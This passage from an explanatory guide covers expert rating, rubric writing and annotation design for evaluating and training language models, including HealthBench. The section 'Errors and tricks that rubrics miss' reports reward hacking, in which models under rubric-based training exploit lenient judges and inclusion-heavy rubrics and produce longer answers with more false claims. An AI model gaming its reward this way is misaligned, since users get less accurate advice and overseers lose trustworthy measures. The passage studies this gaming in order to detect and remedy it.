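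The comparison is imperfect because each sentence received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. Extra ratings make an average steadier, but they wouldn't explain why the professionals' averages for English to German ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31. A more serious concern is that professionals judging other professionals' work might share a taste that ordinary readers don't have.

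The error scheme made a difference even when all the raters were professionals. They ranked the systems similarly with the error scheme and the simple scale, but the scores for individual sentences often differed, with a correlation of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues recommend marking errors when two systems are close in quality, but consider the simple scale good enough for a competition if professionals use it.

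### Rating outside one's field

Raters' expertise is useful only if they receive prompts that match it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report on internal guidelines for GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini. Previously, contractors could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise such as coding or maths. The new rule read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were told to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the prompt contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

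One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the rule wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

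Google's reply is reasonable if the developer keeps style and accuracy ratings separate and still has the note when it analyses them, but much weaker if the form ends in one overall score. A rater without medical training could honestly give answer B a high score for its layout and tone, and the missing referral would not lower that score. This would distort a test of the model even if nobody trained on the ratings.

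Raters can look things up. Eliza Partika, a journalist who worked on Outlier, told Nieman Lab that she did so for science facts and maths. This works well for checking a date or a formula, but less well for catching an omission, because a rater has to suspect that something is missing before she can search for it.

### When qualified people disagree

Qualified raters may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

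Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. For a single psychiatrist, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The panel disagreed most about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and least about answers on ADHD.

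Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that they gave high scores only to answers with an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

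The two raters clearly disagree because they apply different standards, not because they are careless. But their disagreement also exposes a gap in the rubric, which one sentence about explicit reminders could close. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical view. But a psychiatrist can apply a rule she disagrees with, as a referee does. The added sentence would settle which score to record, though not what a chatbot should tell its users.

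Jafari and colleagues' broader claim that each psychiatrist followed a coherent clinical philosophy is less secure. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had done the ratings, so some of their explanations may be rationalisations. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so there is no way to check whether their ratings were consistent over time. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. Jafari and colleagues interpret Rater C's high scores on these scales to mean that Rater C saw the most harm, but elsewhere they define 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that Rater C saw the least.

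Other expert panels show how much agreement depends on the task:

- *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) covers five pathologists who rated explanatory texts.
- *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) includes five clinicians who rated medical answers for qualities such as accuracy and potential harm.
- In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling session.
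- In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts used a rubric to score diagnoses and treatments from both models and doctors.

| Panel | One rater | Average of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Pathologists | 0.14 at most | 0.44 at most |
| Clinicians | about 0.16* | 0.49 |
| Counselling experts, four of five qualities | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
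| Experts in Chinese medicine | about 0.37 to 0.76* | 0.75 to 0.94 |

(The starred figures follow from the panel figures by the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the reliability of one rater to that of an average.)

The experts in Chinese medicine agreed most on diagnoses and least on instructions for using a medicine. This fits the idea that experts agree more when a question has a definite answer, but that pattern doesn't always hold. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts agreed more on empathy (0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure) than on fluency (0.28), although fluency sounds more objective.

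The counselling experts were individually about as unreliable as the psychiatrists, yet their averages look excellent. (The figures of 0.79 to 0.84 are only approximate for any one session, because different experts rated different sessions.) A panel's average can be reliable, in that another panel from the same population would produce a similar one, even if the members don't share a standard. If half of a large panel scores boundaries like Rater A and half like Rater C, the average will reliably be near 3 on answers where one gives a 4 and the other a 2, although neither would give a 3.

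Sometimes a low figure is due to the material being rated. On the fifth counselling quality, which depends on how a counsellor handles a client's resistance to change, the figure for one expert was only 0.03. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the experts had little to judge.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* also reports on ten laypeople, whose averaged ratings were as reliable as the clinicians', at 0.50. But the laypeople rated different qualities, such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding, and their panel was twice as large, so this result doesn't show that they can replace clinicians. The same formula gives a reliability of about 0.09 for one layperson and 0.16 for one clinician.

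### Carelessness, knowledge and professional schools

Two physician raters might disagree about a child with a fever for different reasons. One may have overlooked the child's age, or may specialise in adult medicine and not know how doctors treat fever in small babies. If the child is older and only mildly ill, both may know the facts but have been trained differently, one to examine every such child in person and the other to give advice by phone and wait. The labels look the same in all three cases, so a developer can't find the cause from the labels alone.

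Carelessness is the easiest to detect. A careless rater will often change her answer if the developer shows her the same item some weeks later, and her mistakes won't lean in any particular direction. A rater with a gap in her knowledge gives stable answers, but they should change once somebody shows her the relevant medical guidance. Raters from different professional schools will still disagree after both checks. Their disagreement usually runs in one direction, as it did between Rater A and Rater C, and each rater can state the rule she is following.

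Adding another rater is cheaper than any of this and often settles the disagreement, but it doesn't reveal the cause. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models had answered clinical questions correctly. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, a kappa of 0.61 after correcting for chance agreement. One more physician's rating then resolved 91.6% of the 2,770 unsettled answers. The extra vote probably corrected disagreements caused by a slip, but where the physicians followed different schools of thought, the result depended on which school the extra physician belonged to.

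### What screening by agreement removes

Companies commonly screen applicants by comparing their answers with gold labels. The following invented example illustrates how this affects a pool whose members follow different professional standards.

Suppose 100 qualified people apply. Seventy of them share the standard behind the gold labels and match those labels on 85% of items, because everyone makes occasional mistakes. The other 30 hold a different but defensible standard and match on 65%. An applicant passes by matching at least 15 of 20 test items. If the items are independent, the binomial formula gives a pass rate of about 93% for the majority and 25% for the minority. About 65 people from the majority and 7 from the minority pass, so the minority falls from 30% of applicants to about 10% of accepted raters.

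A stricter or longer test makes the loss worse:

| Pass mark | Majority who pass | Minority who pass | Minority share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 15 of 20 | 93% | 25% | 10% |
| 17 of 20 | 65% | 4% | 3% |
| 30 of 40 | 97% | 12% | 5% |

The longer test in the last row has the same 75% pass mark as the 20-item test, but luck affects its results less. It therefore rejects fewer people from the majority by bad luck, which would normally count as an improvement, but it also lets in fewer from the minority by good luck.

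The screen also affects the finished labels. If three people rate each item, about 66% of panels drawn at random from the original pool include someone from the minority. After the 20-item screen, that falls to about 27%. Most panels will then look unanimous, apart from accidental errors, even on items where the two standards conflict.

Screening raters for agreement with gold labels suits a developer whose raters stand in for its designers, as OpenAI's partly did for InstructGPT. It defeats the purpose when the developer wants to learn what a profession thinks. If Jafari and colleagues had used Rater A's boundary scores as gold labels, Rater C would have failed almost any screening test on boundaries. The remaining psychiatrists would have agreed much more closely, and a buyer might have concluded that psychiatrists agree about boundaries.

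When the developer wants medical facts, screening out the minority of raters who disagree with the gold labels improves the data if those raters are using an outdated standard, but if the labels themselves are outdated, it removes the people most likely to notice the error.

### Testing for competence instead

The screen does not distinguish careless applicants from dissenting ones. An applicant who shares the majority's standard but makes mistakes on 35% of items has the same 25% chance of passing as one from the minority. A developer can often tell them apart by checking which items they missed. Careless applicants miss different items, while dissenting applicants who share a standard tend to miss the same items in the same direction. When a group of applicants does this, the developer has reason to re-examine the gold labels before rejecting anyone.

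Leaving disputed items out of the test is better still. If the labels in the example are yes or no, and the minority slips as often as the majority, on 15% of items, then the minority's lower score means that the two standards conflict on about 29% of items, or roughly six in a test of 20. Without those six items, both groups would pass at the same rate. The test would check knowledge and care, and the developer could decide separately which standards it wants in the pool. To find the disputed items, the developer needs experts from more than one school of thought to answer the test first, because if one person writes all the gold labels, that person's disputed opinions can't be told apart from facts.

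Repeated items can catch carelessness without gold labels, but they can't identify a rater who makes the same mistake each time, so they work best alongside a knowledge test.

A developer can also grade the reasons applicants give for their preferences. An applicant who prefers B because it "covers more ground" has overlooked the missing referral. One who notices that it is missing and explains why she still prefers B may be applying a different standard. Graders may favour reasons from their own school, so graders from at least two schools should assess each reason. This costs more than automatic scoring, though perhaps not much compared with weeks of work at $200 an hour.

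Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical approach before they start, and storing that declaration with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger, while a general chatbot's developer could at least see how the approaches differ. Jafari and colleagues haven't tested this, and learned about their own raters' approaches only by interviewing them after the work was done. Some experts may also be unable to describe their approach until they have to choose in a difficult case.

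## Writing guidelines, rubrics and answer templates

Experts who can't describe their approach until they have to decide a difficult case will also struggle to write a guideline from scratch. It is easier to label a few dozen real prompts and answers first, then write down the rules behind those choices.

### Drafting and revising the standard

Several raters separately apply the draft guidelines to a small pilot set. The team collects the items the raters disagree on, works out why they disagree, revises the draft and tests it on new items. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) suggest asking, for each disagreement, whether the task design caused a mistake, whether the wording is ambiguous, and whether clearer wording would resolve it or the task really depends on personal judgement.

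Suppose five physicians in a pilot score answer B for completeness. Three give it a 5 because it covers many topics, and two give it a 2 because it never tells the parent to go to urgent care. The scoring rule is unclear, since the physicians agree about the medicine, and one sentence on how to score missing urgent instructions would fix it. If they instead disagree about whether a mildly ill four-year-old can wait a day at home, the cause may be their different training. A more detailed rule could make their labels match, but only by adopting one of the two views. The developer should then reconsider whose judgement it meant to record, and either choose a view openly or keep both labels.

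Kraus and Kroll also warn against trying to define everything. They retell a story from 1999 about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll prefer to rely on concepts that most people understand but can't define precisely. This suits a project that collects opinions but is much less suitable for one that applies a single policy, since a short definition did not improve agreement in the Röttger experiment.

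In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a more formal procedure to write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators separately wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two drafts and kept only the criteria on which there was consensus. The team then looked for contradictions and overlaps, and spot-checked rubrics against other answers.

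Authors who haven't seen the answers can't tailor the criteria to an answer they like. They also can't respond to the mistakes models make, so the final check on real answers is important. The consensus rule is riskier because it removes a criterion, such as a caution about doses, if only one of two physicians thinks of it, even if the other forgot it. The reviewer should ask the other physician before deleting it.

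Each revision of the guidelines needs a version number, and each label should include the number of the version the rater used. Otherwise, if scores fall between March and April, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the rule got stricter. When a rule changes halfway through a project, the team has to re-rate the earlier items or keep the two batches separate.

### What each document fixes

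| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The standard: what counts as good and which qualities come first | How the standard applies to this answer |
| Rubric | Which points count, and how much each is worth | Whether the answer meets each point |
| Template | The form of the rating and of the reasons for it | The standard, unless the boxes imply one |

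The boxes on a form often imply a weighting. A form with four equal boxes gives tone the same weight as accuracy, even if nobody intended it.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) borrows two useful distinctions from education research. With a holistic rubric, the rater applies all the criteria at once, and with an analytic one she judges each criterion separately. A general rubric works for many tasks, and a task-specific one works for a single task. The physician's four-box form is analytic, and it is general enough that she could also use it to rate a poem, so it can't include a line about urgent care. A rubric written for the fever prompt can include that line, but somebody has to write a new rubric for every prompt.

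### Scoring the fever answers again

On the four-box form, B beat A by 19 to 15. Suppose a physician instead writes a rubric for this prompt:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent, first, to go to urgent care | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cautions the parent about doses of medicine | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has a clear layout | 2 | 0 | 2 |
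| Total | 19 | 14 | 9 |

A now wins by 14 to 9. The weights matter as much to this result as the inclusion of the referral. If every criterion were worth one point, B would win by 3 to 2 even with the referral included. With the other weights unchanged, A wins only if the referral is worth more than 5 points. At 10 points, the referral outweighs everything else combined, so an answer without it can never beat an answer with it.

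Changing the weights on the four-box form wouldn't achieve the same thing. A beats B only on accuracy, by one point, so for A to win, accuracy would need more than five times the weight of each of the other boxes. A would then win for a reason unrelated to the missing referral, and the new weights could easily produce bad results on other prompts.

If the four-box form had asked for an overall preference before the fields, it would have preserved the physician's choice of A. The developer would see a row in which she prefers A but her totals favour B. One such conflict could be a slip, but if a hundred rows conflict and the raters give similar reasons, the form probably lacks a criterion. A rater who already knows her totals may match her preference to them, while one who states a preference for A first may mark A's boxes more generously. A developer can measure both effects by asking half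 of the raters for their preference before the fields and the other half after.

### Moving expert judgement from rating to writing

The weighted rubric scores the right answer higher because its author knew how much the referral mattered. Once she has written it, a student or a language model can do the scoring. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how data companies now divide this work. Some workers write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others apply them to chatbot answers or write ideal answers to match. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours.

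The expert's opinion then enters once, when the rubric is written, and affects every later score. For the mildly ill four-year-old, one physician might give 10 points for sending the child to a doctor today, and another for explaining how to care for the child at home. Graders will agree closely under either rubric because they all apply the same standard. If three physicians had each rated the answers by their own standards, the buyer could have seen them disagree.

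*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measures how much the choice of rubric affects scores. An AI agent independently wrote three rubrics for each coding task. The three sets looked much alike, each averaging just over ten criteria per rubric, but a submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as it did when a judge repeatedly applied the same one. All three rubrics came from the same AI system, so this doesn't show how much human experts would differ. A developer could find out by having two experts separately write rubrics for a sample of prompts and comparing the resulting scores.

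### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. It tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using weighted criteria that physicians wrote. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply across many conversations, and one covers emergency referrals.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated health summaries, reused these rubrics. It graded 3,474 summaries against a total of 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. About 70% described something an answer should include, and the rest described something it should avoid.

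The automated grader, GPT-4.1, receives one criterion at a time and marks it as met or not met. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. On the fever rubric, A would score 0.74 and B 0.47.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements that OpenAI had collected to check its grader, GPT-4.1. These came from 186 of the project's 262 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the criterion, and that the grader agreed with them about as often. The grader scored 0.709 on macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally although "met" is much more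 common. This check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it gives little evidence of how well the grader handles the far more numerous conversation-specific criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in these labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a prompt with no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A team that wants more agreement may therefore do better to add missing context to a prompt, such as a child's age, than to reword the criterion, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate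 lasting differences of judgement from momentary slips, and their conclusion that the limit on agreement is largely structural is too strong.

Disagreements over single criteria can add up. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians applied 911 identically worded criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of them, but their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. The gap between A and B on the fever rubric is only slightly larger, at 0.26.

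*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that two groups of physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. For example, an answer to the fever question might say that fever "can be serious in a baby this young" without telling the parent to seek emergency care. Graders might then disagree about whether to award the 10 points. The rubric's author can prevent this by stating that the answer must tell the parent to seek emergency care.

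Other fields have adopted the same method. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, has 15 to 40 weighted checks per task, and its automated judge sees examples that human experts have scored. Longer lists leave the grader less to interpret, but whoever writes the list must make more judgements about how to weight the checks.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A developer can also train a model on its rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at Scale AI had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually working from a reference answer. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, for example "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned the points by avoiding the mistake. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them,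 and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers tried two ways of calculating the reward. In the first, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall, which suggests that fixed weights lose something, as they did on the physician's form. But it is harder to audit, because nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria.

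The researchers then compared several sources of reward on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that they had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

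Prompt-specific rubrics did better than a fixed list of general criteria in the main experiments. The gains from rubrics may be partly inflated because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. A model trained to satisfy that judge would probably score well with it in testing. Rubric training also gave a relative improvement of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's preferences have little influence.

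In this table, model-written rubrics look as good as those by physicians. Zhang and colleagues reached a very different result in *RubricBench*. They had judge models choose the better of two answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, or with a human-written one:

| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
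| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The two studies are compatible. The judges in *RubricBench* wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, while the best model-written rubrics at Scale AI drew on a reference answer that contained much of the expertise. Zhang and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap of roughly 27 percentage points would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

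In one example of what the models missed, a user asked what savings would result from "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

In *RubricBench*, all seven judges in the main comparison did at least slightly better with a rubric they wrote themselves than with none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that a poor rubric can do more harm than having none, but these results don't support that as a general rule. The judges' own rubrics did fail on safety questions, where most judges were right less than 40% of the time, compared with around 90% with human-written rubrics. Showing a model similar human-written rubrics before it writes its own may help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that this brought the model's criteria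 closer to human-written ones.

### Errors and tricks that rubrics miss

Even a good physician's rubric covers only what she thought to include. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one clinical error at a time into otherwise unchanged answers and scoring both versions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or management. Yet both versions often received the same score under the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high leaves the score almost unchanged.

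Under the fever rubric, for example, an answer could warn the parent to be careful with doses, then recommend a dangerous dose, and still get the 4 points for caution.

In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that detailed rubrics told the two apart mainly through criteria that checked specific facts. When they removed those criteria, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but a rubric's author has to anticipate the error first. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some of the remaining errors. Both methods also flagged some of the original, correct answers.

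A gap in a training reward can teach a model to make more of the mistakes that a gap in a test would only hide. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can raise its score without improving: exploiting a judge that applies the rubric badly, and exploiting the rubric itself.

To study grading errors, researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck whether its answers met the criteria. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly earned credits on medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, or counting something the answer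 had only implied. Rubric authors can make the first mistake less likely by putting one requirement in each criterion.

The second problem persisted with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare the medical model before and after it was trained with the better judge. The models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Training raised completeness by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

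The researchers suspect the balance of the criteria was to blame. In a sample of their rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the problem. Their rubrics also came from an automated system, and the judges without a rubric were still models, which may prefer short answers more than patients do. But the imbalance isn't confined to automated rubrics, since about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench also rewards including something.

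A model trained on the fever prompt could learn to open every answer about a child's health with an instruction to go to urgent care. The rubric for this prompt rightly doesn't penalise that instruction, because the baby needs urgent care. The developer also needs prompts about children who can safely stay at home, with rubrics that deduct points for sending them to urgent care.

Researchers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the list varies between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faults in the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

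### Traces that forms leave in data

Instructions can also shape what people write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or other test items after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 60% of the items workers wrote had the same pattern. In the Quoref dataset, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, as did nearly 60% of the collected questions.

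To check whether the task itself called for such questions, Parmar and colleagues collected new items for two of the datasets without showing any examples, and the patterns became much less common. The patterns also inflated test results. Small models trained on the full data scored about 7% lower on questions without the pattern, and larger ones scored about 3% lower. These models are now very old, and the effect may not be the same size in current ones. But the workers' tendency to copy examples is still relevant to any project that asks raters to write reasons, ideal answers or rubrics. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a growing pool, and checking for repeated wording during collection.

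Every HelpSteer3 explanation starts with a set sentence, so wording always repeats across explanations. The sentence makes it easy to check whether an explanation matches its score, but a reader can't learn from it how the rater thinks. The word limit may also mean that a rater with three reasons has room for only one.

Someone who receives only the finished data can look for signs that the form influenced raters' judgements. If most explanations repeat the names of the form's boxes ("B is clearer and more complete") and rarely mention anything in the answers, raters may be justifying their scores instead of explaining their preference. If the overall preference matches the higher total in nearly every row, raters may be working out one from the other. Neither pattern is proof. On easy items, for example, an honest rater's preference and totals will usually match.

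### Recording the rule behind a label

A label alone doesn't show which part of a guideline led to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes guideline-centred annotation, in which raters mark every rule that applies to an item without knowing which label each rule leads to. The researchers then convert the rules to labels with a fixed table.

In one study, four annotators used 12 rules to judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair chose labels in the usual way, and the other pair chose rules. The second pair chose different rules for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these the rules led to the same label, so ordinary labelling would have counted them as agreement. The pair who chose labels said that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the rules mainly for difficult sentences.

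Recording rules took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for recording labels. The study had only two people on each method, too few to establish whether guideline-centred annotation improves the labels, and the pair who recorded rules agreed slightly less on the final labels. But when raters record rules, the team can see which ones they keep confusing and therefore which sentences of the guideline to rewrite.

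Having raters mark which rules apply, instead of giving a score, can also save work later. If a physician marks "leaves out an urgent instruction" instead of a 2 for completeness, the developer can change the penalty for that omission and recalculate every score without asking her again. Ruggeri and colleagues advise against collecting the rule and the label together, because a rater could decide on the label first and then find a rule to fit it. With their method, as with any fixed list, a rater can't mark a rule that nobody has written.

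### What a good form adds

Forms also prevent mistakes. A rater who reads a fluent, well-organised answer may not notice what is missing, but she has to check if the form includes the question "Does the answer tell the parent where to go, and how soon?" Without that question, a physician at the end of a long shift could miss the referral in B.

A fixed form also makes reasons easier to check. If a rater writes that response B "feels less safe", a reviewer can only guess what she means. The reviewer can check her reason in seconds if the form requires her to name the most serious fault and quote the relevant passage, or to state what is missing.

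New raters can learn a list of specific checks faster than an expert's general sense of quality. Studies of judge models offer some indirect support. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that rubrics helped small judge models most, and Farrow and colleagues found that weak and strong graders performed more alike as rubrics became more specific. Neither study tested whether people learn faster with such a list.

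The form can provide these benefits without replacing the physician's own judgement. For the fever question, it could first ask her to say in her own words which answer she would want this parent to receive and why. The specific checks would come next, followed by a box for anything important the form left out. Last, it would ask whether she still prefers the same answer, and the developer would keep both choices. If she changes her mind because a check drew her attention to the missing referral, the form has helped her catch a mistake. If she changes it only because the totals favour B, her reasons should show that, provided the form asks for them.

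## Collecting ratings before raters influence one another

Asking the physician for her preference before she fills in the boxes stops her totals from changing it, but other people still can. If she hears that two colleagues chose B, she may reread A looking for faults.

### Practise, rate, lock, discuss

Raters first calibrate on practice items. The team keeps these items out of the dataset because raters who have heard one another's views on them can no longer rate them independently. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 papers on subjective labelling, describes using such a pilot round to test the labels, train the raters and find out who isn't qualified.

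Calibration can create shared errors. Suppose the most senior physician in the session says, wrongly, that a two-month-old with a fever can wait until morning. If the others believe him, they will all repeat the mistake in the actual rating, and their ratings will agree. Whoever leads the session should explain how to use the scale and leave medical questions to the guideline or to the raters.

Each rater then works alone, seeing the prompt and the two answers but no other ratings, running tally or suggestion from a model. The software should also vary which answer comes first. If people tend to favour whatever they read last, raters who all read the same answer last will lean towards it even if they work alone.

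Shared chat rooms, such as the one OpenAI ran for InstructGPT, are harder to handle because everyone in the room can see a reply about how to label an item they are still rating. Questions about how the form works are harmless. The team can hold questions about a specific item until everyone has rated it, or mark the item as discussed.

Once a rater submits her answer, the software locks it and records the time. She sees the other raters' answers only after that. If she changes her mind after a discussion, the software saves her new answer in a separate field. If it overwrote the old one, a buyer couldn't tell whether five physicians had agreed from the start or one had persuaded the other four.

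### Two blind ratings, or one rating and a review

The cheapest way to involve a second person is sequential review, in which a reviewer sees the first rater's answer and approves or changes it. In blind double rating, two people rate the same item without seeing each other's answers.

Suppose a full rating takes a physician 10 minutes, checking someone else's takes 4, and both cost $200 an hour. For 1,000 items, before anyone settles a disagreement:

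| Design | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential review | 233 | $46,700 |
| Blind double rating | 333 | $66,700 |
| Sequential review, with blind double rating on a random 15% | 248 | $49,700 |

To see what the extra money buys, suppose also that each physician has a one-in-five chance of overlooking the missing referral and choosing B. Under blind double rating of 100 similar items, both physicians choose A on 64, they split on 32, and both choose B on 4. Under sequential review, the first physician chooses B on 20 items. Suppose the reviewer, who has read the first physician's confident reasons, corrects half of these errors and leaves every A unchanged. The final file then has 10 wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the 80 right answers she also approved.

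Blind rating doesn't by itself make the final labels more accurate. If a third physician breaks the 32 ties, about 10 answers will still be wrong, the same as under review. But the developer knows which 32 items to recheck. If the two physicians discuss them, the one who noticed the missing referral can point it out, and the errors could fall to 4. The developer also learns roughly how often its physicians make mistakes, whereas a reviewer's correction rate also depends on how willing the reviewer is to correct them.

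*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) reports experiments on sequential judgement outside labelling. Participants chose which of two answers to a question was correct, either independently or after seeing earlier participants' choices. Across 25 questions, independent voting produced more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, independent voting produced 24 correct majorities and sequential voting produced 17. Yet seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate on average, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. In a second experiment, 100 people answered each question in turn. The group eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but when the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the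 mistaken majority remained through all 100 votes.

Unlike these participants, a reviewer can read the first rater's reasons and has the job of finding faults. Review works well when a fault is easy to verify, such as code that doesn't run. For judgements like the physician's, the reviewer can lock her own choice before opening her colleague's. That costs nearly as much as blind double rating, but gives the developer both an independent opinion and a review. The third design in the table is a cheaper compromise. It costs about 6% more than review alone and lets the developer estimate how much the reviewers are missing.

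### The error of an average

Independence matters because averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share. Suppose n raters score an item and the developer averages their scores. The expected squared error of the average is:

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

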